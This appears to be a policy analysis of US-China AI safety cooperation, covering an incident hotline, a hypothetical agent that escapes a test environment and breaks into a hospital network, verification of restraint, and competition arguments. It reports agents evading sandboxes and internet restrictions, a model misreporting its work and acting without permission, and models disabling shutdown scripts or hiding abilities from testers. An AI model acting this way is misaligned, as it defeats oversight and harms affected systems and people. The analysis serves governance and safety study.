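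Experts suggest different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

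These proposals are compatible if each kind of incident goes to a different level of government. Technical staff could exchange messages about any unauthorised cross-border access, ministers could join if people are in danger, and the presidents could handle threats to nuclear systems. Two technical teams could handle an alert for each of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has warned, which would be too many for two presidents.

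Countries need a way to verify alerts because a criminal could send a false one to make a hospital disconnect its systems. AI can also imitate an official's voice, so a phone call is poor proof of identity. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carried encrypted text, and its operators exchanged test messages every hour. A channel for AI incidents could similarly use digitally signed messages and frequent tests.

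A secure line only helps if the other country answers it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. An American-Soviet agreement of 1971 is a better model because it required each country to notify the other immediately of an accident with a nuclear weapon that could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. A similar rule for AI could require the country receiving an alert to acknowledge it within an hour, and the country where the AI agent is running to try to stop the agent.

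### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an agent on rented servers in Oregon. The agent leaves its test environment and uses a password stolen from a maintenance contractor to enter a hospital network in Nanjing. It changes a setting, and laboratory results stop reaching the wards. The table assumes that the channel works and everyone responds quickly.

| Hour | Who knows | Who can stop it | What someone can safely disclose |
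|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | The developer, if its monitoring caught the agent | Nothing yet |
| 1 | Hospital staff find missing results and an unfamiliar administrator account | The hospital can disconnect its network and use paper records, but the agent keeps running | To the CAC: times, internet addresses and the effect on patients, without medical records |
| 2 | The CAC knows that the traffic comes from a server in Oregon, but not who rents it | The cloud provider or the developer | To Washington: the addresses and times, and a question about whether this is an American agent |
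| 3 | American officials contact the cloud provider, which identifies its customer | The cloud provider can disconnect the servers | To Beijing: that Washington has the message and is tracing the source |
| 4 | The developer recognises its agent | The developer pauses the agent and cuts the servers' outside connections | To Beijing: that the source is an AI test, that the agent has stopped, and which accounts it used |
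| 6 | Both governments know the probable cause | The hospital closes the accounts and removes any programs left behind | A list of changed files and ways to recognise those programs, but not the model's weights or the design of the test |
| 24 | The hospital has compared its own logs with the developer's list | The hospital and the developer, if the agent left copies | A first written account, with any gaps marked |

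Without a channel, the CAC has an American address at hour 2 but no agreed place to send its question. The developer may not know about the intrusion yet, and once it finds out, it could take a day to tell California. Chinese officials might spend a day or more wondering whether the United States had attacked a hospital.

At hour 3, the Americans depend on the cloud provider to cooperate voluntarily, because officials have no dedicated power to order a disconnection. If a Chinese company's agent entered an Ohio hospital's systems, Chinese officials would have a stronger legal position because they could use Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law. They would still have to find the operator, which could be difficult if the agent used an open-weights model running abroad.

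The hardest thing to disclose is how the agent got in. A stolen password is easy to report, because the hospital can cancel it. If the agent instead used an unknown flaw in common medical software, a full description would help the hospital but could also help someone attack American hospitals. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and American critics worry that intelligence services can use those reports. The United States could first tell the hospital which service to switch off, then explain the flaw once the software's maker has a fix ready.

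### Would the other government believe the alert?

A government that had carried out an attack might also claim that it was an accident. Suppose that Chinese officials initially consider an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Washington to report an accident 90% of the time if one has happened, and to make the same claim 60% of the time if it is hiding an attack. Hearing the claim then raises the probability of an accident only slightly:

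(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

Now suppose that Washington also lists every account the agent controls, so that the hospital can lock it out. An attacker would rarely give up its access like this. If it did so only 5% of the time, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the probability would be:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%

The percentages are invented, but they show why an alert should contain information the victim can check and use, which would achieve much more than a phone call expressing regret.

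### Hopes and suspicions

Supporters of the channel see value in starting small. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and be a confidence-building measure, VOA reported. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the most realistic goal is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. The hospital case supports this view, because a list of addresses and a prompt reply could prevent a crisis without any wider agreement on AI.

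McGuire also thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship currently allows. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sceptics can be wrong about whether governments will talk. In May Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers showed almost no support for formal talks with China on AI governance, but four months later the two leaders agreed to a dialogue. The sceptics have been more accurate on substance, since two months after that agreement there was still no public definition of an incident.

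Others fear the talks might hurt their own side. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan says Washington appears to want joint risk management while keeping its technological advantage. On the American side, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

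An alert system can avoid much of this because it need not limit what either country builds. Disclosure is a more serious problem. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and that Chan suggests starting with technical details that reveal little. A government could also send false questions to learn how quickly the other side traces an intrusion, or to make a rival developer stop valuable work. To limit such abuse, each question should include evidence of a particular intrusion, and the recipient should only have to stop the agent responsible.

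### Using the AI institutes

Triolo suggests that the channel's technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions. In November 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, the European Union and several other governments launched a network of AI safety institutes, whose members have tested models together. China was not a founding member. The members' shared methods would help them interpret each other's evidence, but they have weeks to prepare for a joint test, while an alert may come without warning at any hour.

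Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes at least nine full-time staff, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40 of them. CAISI would probably need more money and a clear mandate before it could staff the line.

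## How competition between the United States and China shapes the rules

Washington and Beijing would give up little by warning each other about accidents. Limits on what developers may build or release are harder to accept, because each government fears that the other's developers would catch up or pull ahead. American politicians cite that fear when they resist strict oversight, and Chinese officials have a similar one. But rivalry has also led to some of the toughest controls on AI in either country.

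### The argument against strict oversight

The argument has three premises:

1. Safeguards slow a developer down.
2. The rival's developers do not face comparable rules.
3. Falling behind the rival would be worse than the added risk from weaker safeguards.

Someone who accepts all three premises can take the dangers of AI seriously and still oppose strict rules. Trump came close to stating the whole argument in a CBS interview in early November. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he said "I don't mind guardrails" but did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes his second premise, "And China has no guardrails, by the way."

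Companies reason the same way about each other. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic dropped a commitment not to go ahead with a model if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that, given the competition, keeping the commitment would not make the world safer. Mowshowitz thinks the retreat made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other's promises, a harm that people who make this argument usually leave out.

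Sam Altman of OpenAI has rejected at least the strong form of the argument. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he said, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

Two days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-run China Daily more bluntly called the appeals by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports.

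Amodei's essay gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion. He also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible and the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, according to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek article that relays the Guardian's reporting. A Chinese official could fairly read this as a proposal to slow down while China was behind and to keep it behind. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia as saying that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

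China also expects AI to drive its economy. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of the country's strategic advisory committee on AI, who said at a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount." Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Beijing also objects to who would set the pace. ETV Bharat reported that the foreign ministry wants the United Nations to take the main role and says no single country or company can solve the problem.

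None of these reasons requires China to believe that AI is safe. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* notes that Beijing and Trump replied to Amodei in similar ways, but they differ on safety. Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, while the Chinese ministry asked for stronger safeguards against loss of control, a day after China published guidance on that danger.

### Do safeguards slow a developer?

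Safeguards can cost a developer money, delay its releases or slow its research. These effects are very different, and a law can cause one without the others.

Reporting and auditing mainly cost money. Public figures are scarce, but a developer that employed 100 people solely on compliance, at $1 million each, would spend $100 million. That would be about 0.15% of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic, but a fifth of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. This difference supports the decision in California and elsewhere to spare smaller developers the heavier duties.

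Reviewing models before release delays them, but the delays need not add up. If officials take 30 days to test each model, the developer can train the next one in the meantime, so its tenth model comes out about 30 days later than it would have without reviews, not 300. The developer may lose sales to a faster competitor during each delay, but its research can continue at almost the same speed.

Slowing research hurts a company's competitive position more than other kinds of restraint do. According to Kanchwala, Altman said that OpenAI's decision to slow internal development had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. As chief executive, Altman is well placed to know, but he also has reasons to stress his company's sacrifice.

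In other cases, a company that holds back a model gives up less than it seems to. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's explanation that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more willing to push ahead without permission. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to scrap the release. Altman attributed the decision to the normal course of business.

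Weak safeguards slow developers too. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models the week before, after an agent got past the company's internet restrictions. An estimate of how much a safeguard slows development should therefore subtract the pauses it prevents. The first premise is true of a speed limit on research, but doubtful for incident reports, audits and short reviews.

### Does China have no guardrails?

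Trump's claim about China is false. Most general chatbots there need official acceptance before launch, and officials can inspect providers and suspend their services.

A more careful claim, that China has no compulsory rules on catastrophic risk comparable to California's, is largely correct so far. Chinese launch tests concentrate on content and leave out models for internal use. But the competition argument is about how much the rules slow Chinese developers, and weeks of preparing thousands of questions on politics and discrimination delay a company as much as weeks of testing for biological weapons. The federal rules that Trump was defending contain no compulsory test for catastrophic risk either.

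China is also adding rules for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The policy requires developers to improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says would be the first in the world. The government also confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law.

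Chinese regulators may still not be strict. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. If officials finish the standard but enforce it only against companies that embarrass them, American developers could complain that the competition is unfair. At present, though, the United States has no strict federal rules that China has failed to match.

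### Would falling behind be worse than the added risk?

How competition shapes the rules depends partly on how far ahead the United States is. In September Trump said the lead was at least a year and perhaps 18 months, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark results into one index, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. Trump's estimate is therefore near or above the top of Epoch's range, though both countries' models have changed since Epoch made its estimate.

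An average can also hide tasks on which there is little or no gap. One Chinese open-weights model, Kimi K2.7, reproduced the hacking result that led to the suspension of Fable 5. In August a newer model, Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a UK AISI test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. These two isolated results don't measure overall quality, but they show that Chinese developers already have some of the abilities that worry American officials.

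A 30-day review uses up about a twelfth of the American lead over China if that lead is a year, and a quarter if it is four months. The delay is more serious when the lead is shorter, but a shorter lead is also worth less, because Chinese developers will soon offer the same ability anyway, often as weights that anyone can download.

Falling behind could still be dangerous. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. American officials would have good reason to write the same about a superior Chinese model. But being ahead does not protect a country from its own AI agents. Chinese experts made this point in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published by the state-owned Global Times. The newspaper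 has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the summer's incidents support it, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a leading American laboratory.

The third premise compares two expected losses. A safeguard is worth having if

(reduction in the chance of disaster × harm of disaster) > (increase in the chance of falling behind × harm of falling behind)

Suppose a review lowers the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point and raises the chance of falling behind by one point. The review is worthwhile if the disaster would be more than twice as bad as falling behind. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a general appeal to competition is not enough to decide whether a rule is worthwhile, because rules differ in how much they raise the chance of falling behind. A duty to report incidents adds almost nothing to that chance, so even a small benefit would justify it.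 A year-long halt in training would have to prevent a great deal of harm to be justified.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence. That weakens the claim that any delay could be fatal, though a country can become dangerous without racing.

### Controls that come from rivalry

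Competition with China makes Washington reluctant to regulate its AI developers but quick to control who can use their products. Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in June 2026 it took two Anthropic models offline because foreigners could use them. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, argues that the June order turned voluntary review into required oversight. China also makes security demands. For example, it questioned Nvidia about possible back doors. Chip restrictions were still causing friction when Trump and Xi met in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

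One test of whether such controls improve safety is whether they change what a model does or only who can use it. Chip restrictions make it harder for Chinese companies to train and run large models, but they don't require anyone to test a model or fix its faults. They might delay a dangerous Chinese model but would not affect an equally dangerous American one. The nationality limits in the June order did not improve Fable 5 either. The improvement came from the new classifier, which Anthropic could have added under an order without those limits.

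Protecting a model's weights from theft more plausibly helps the United States both compete with China and keep AI safe. It makes the model harder to steal for a Chinese intelligence service and for a criminal gang that wants a copy without safeguards.

Limits on access can also hurt people who defend computer systems. The Standard reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weights model, to investigate the July intrusion because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. According to Rostoum, Anthropic asked the security expert Katie Moussouris to assess the research behind the June order, and she concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. The researchers had essentially asked Fable 5 to fix some faulty code, which is the kind of request defenders make every day. Moussouris's opinion carries less weight than an independent inquiry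 would, because Anthropic requested her assessment.

Each side also lists the other's controls as a threat. The newest Chinese guidance document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), lists export controls by "individual countries" as a risk to AI safety because they could cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. TC260 is the national committee that drafts many of China's AI standards under the CAC's guidance. Export controls that the United States justifies as safety measures therefore give China a safety argument for building its own chips.

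### Are the two regimes converging?

Convergence means that rules become more alike over time. The table compares national policy in the United States and China since September 2024, a useful starting point because China then published its first AI safety framework with an explicit loss-of-control scenario. "Unclear" means the evidence is too thin or conflicting to show a direction.

| Aspect | Direction | Evidence |
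|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Converging | Officials in both countries speak of loss of control and of keeping humans in charge, though only Washington says "Super Intelligence" |
| Risks named | Converging | Both name cyberattacks, weapons and agents that evade controls; China also names threats to its political system |
| Legal force | Diverging | China is drafting a mandatory standard for agents; federal testing in the United States is voluntary |
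| Timing of checks | Converging | China checks public services before launch; since June 2026 the United States has had a framework for testing before release, which developers may decline |
| Authority | Unclear | Security officials have become more prominent in both countries, but the CAC still leads in China and several agencies share the work in the United States |
| Appeal rights | Unclear | Neither country guarantees a hearing before every urgent order, and the American bills that would add court review have not passed |
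| Open weights | Diverging | Chinese policy supports open models and criticises closed ones as opaque; American controls concentrate on access to closed models |

The best-documented change is in the risks that China's frameworks name. According to The Straits Times, the 2024 framework said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Framework 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, describes cases already reported in which models disabled a shutdown script after users told them to stop, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into real systems to improve a test score. According to the framework, such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and their safety tests less reliable. It also raises the question of whether AI that improves itself could advance too fast for humans to control.

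American agencies gave similar warnings about agents in their October guidance. Enikos.gr reported that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume. Beijing and the White House may have less in common, because Trump has dismissed fears about risks that his own agencies are preparing for.

Even before these incidents, the 2025 paper *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* found overlapping concerns in the two countries about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems. Saad Siddiqui and colleagues analysed more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages. The documents show what governments and companies say they worry about, which can differ from what they will enforce.

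The two governments still rank the risks differently. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen Yixin's September essay listed six main dangers, including one to the security of China's political regime. No American law on frontier models treats criticism of the government as a safety risk. A shared phrase such as "human control" can hide this difference, because in China it also means control by the Communist Party.

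Framework 3.0 says that outsiders can hardly audit the safety mechanisms of a closed model, and that users can remove those of an open one, after which the developer cannot repair every copy. Neither China nor the United States forbids developers to publish weights, but the two governments treat different dangers as urgent. Chinese officials point to powerful closed American models, and Washington has used its emergency measures to keep such models from foreigners.

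### Rival explanations

Competition is only one possible reason for this pattern. The table sets it beside four others.

| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains badly | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared technology and incidents | Similar lists of risks | Different legal force | Both governments tighten the same rule after an accident in either country |
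| Borrowing of rules | Matching definitions in American states | China's lack of a compute threshold | New rules repeat another country's definitions, exceptions or mistakes |
| Domestic politics | China's content checks; changes of tone in Washington | Similar warnings about agents | Rules change after an election or leadership decision, with no change in the technology |
| State capacity | Reliance on companies' own tests in the United States | Refusals to slow development | Rules expand soon after an agency gains staff or money |
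| Strategic competition | Export controls; limits on foreign access | California's and China's rules for their own developers | Rules loosen when the rival catches up and tighten when the lead is secure |

Shared incidents probably explain much of the agreement on risks. Framework 3.0 came out eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion and describes an intrusion of that kind. But Chinese officials had already written about loss of control in 2024, so the incidents made an existing concern more concrete.

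Borrowing of rules is easiest to see within the United States. Mowshowitz relays Anthropic's claim that its safety policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones, and that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then put the idea into law. Anthropic is praising itself, but New York did change its law to match California's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. Evidence that China copied American rules, or the reverse, is much weaker. China has not adopted a threshold based on training compute, the most recognisable feature of Western frontier laws.

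Domestic politics could explain the timing of Trump's change of tone. In late September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", but six weeks later he was open to guardrails and willing to work with Democrats on them. His party had just lost the House and the Senate, as CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) recounts, and no known shift in the contest with China explains the change. One interview is weak evidence, however, and he kept his condition about China. Domestic politics also explains China's content rules better than competition does, because checking a chatbot's answers about Chinese history gives China no advantage over the United States.

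State capacity helps explain which tools each government uses. The CAC can process hundreds of filings through its provincial offices, while CAISI is small and depends on companies' cooperation. But Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. That could be why China requires content tests first and covers catastrophic risk only in guidance.

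Competition still best explains the controls on foreigners and both governments' refusal to slow down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve talks with China, The Straits Times reported. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough would make Washington less willing to talk, even if the breakthrough made both countries' models more dangerous.

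Two future events would distinguish between the explanations better than more documents could. The first is a serious accident abroad caused by a Chinese company's AI agent. If the shared-incident explanation is right, both countries would respond by tightening their rules for domestic developers. If the competition explanation is right, Washington would mainly restrict Chinese models. The second event is a Chinese model taking a clear lead while Democrats control Congress. Domestic politics would then favour new American safeguards, while competition would favour dropping safeguards.

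### Could either government verify the other's restraint?

A government is more likely to restrain its own developers if it can check that its rival is doing the same. How well it can check depends on what the rival has promised.

Promises about open-weights models are the easiest to check. American and British testers can download a Chinese one and examine it without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. Chinese testers can learn something about a hosted American model by sending it questions, if they can get an account, but they cannot inspect its weights. Limits on foreign access would let them learn even less.

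Promises about training runs are harder to check. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its cooling equipment, but a photograph cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could examine records from randomly chosen chips. Suppose that a country declares a million advanced chips and a developer secretly uses 29,000 of them, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 100 days. If inspectors check 100 chips, the chance of finding at least one from the secret run is:

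1 − (1 − 0.029)^100 ≈ 95%

That is a good result for a small inspection, but it holds only if nobody can falsify the records and the country has declared all its chips. If the run takes place in an undeclared data centre, the inspection has no chance of detecting it. Intelligence agencies would have to find the building from its chip purchases or power use.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods for verifying rules on large-scale AI, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually use these methods, with enough overlap for one to detect violations that another misses. They add that engineers have not yet built or properly tested much of the equipment.

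Neither government seems ready to accept the other's monitoring equipment. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said in September, according to CBS News. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists back doors in chips as a security risk, and China has already objected to American location tracking. Both sides would need to be able to inspect the design of any monitoring device, and the device would have to be prevented from revealing trade secrets.

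Some promises would be nearly impossible to check even with access. One is the agreement Bessent described in November, to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. An inspector who confirmed that a weapons system has an approval button still could not tell whether an officer in wartime would think before pressing it.

A limit on capability has a similar problem. According to Kanchwala, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the Hong Kong forum that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A foreign inspector is unlikely to predict this if the developer can't.

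### What is worth doing alone

Many safeguards are worth having even if the rival country does nothing. For example, a tested way to stop an AI agent protects an American hospital from an American company's accident. Incident reports and secure model weights are also useful whatever China does. These measures cost little compared with a frontier developer's revenue and hardly slow its research. A government that waited to verify its rival's safeguards before adopting them would expose its own citizens to risk for no competitive gain.

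One-sided speed limits are riskier. Amodei's latest essay proposes one on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. Suppose that American developers start seven months ahead and slow to 80% of their normal pace, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month:

7 ÷ 0.20 = 35 months

At half speed, the American lead would last only 14 months. The actual times could be longer, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and a slower leader would give them less to copy. They could also be shorter if AI self-improvement lets a follower speed up suddenly. Either way, a brief or mild slowdown would not immediately end the lead, so a government could try one without a treaty and set a date to reconsider it.

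A country could also make its restraint conditional on what its rival does. Mowshowitz suggests a version of this for companies in his post on GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic would hold back new versions of its strongest models until the end of 2026, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. Anthropic could safely keep this promise because it would see a competitor's release the day it happened. The method is much less reliable for recursive self-improvement, which happens inside a laboratory, so a rival might be months ahead before anyone outside knew.
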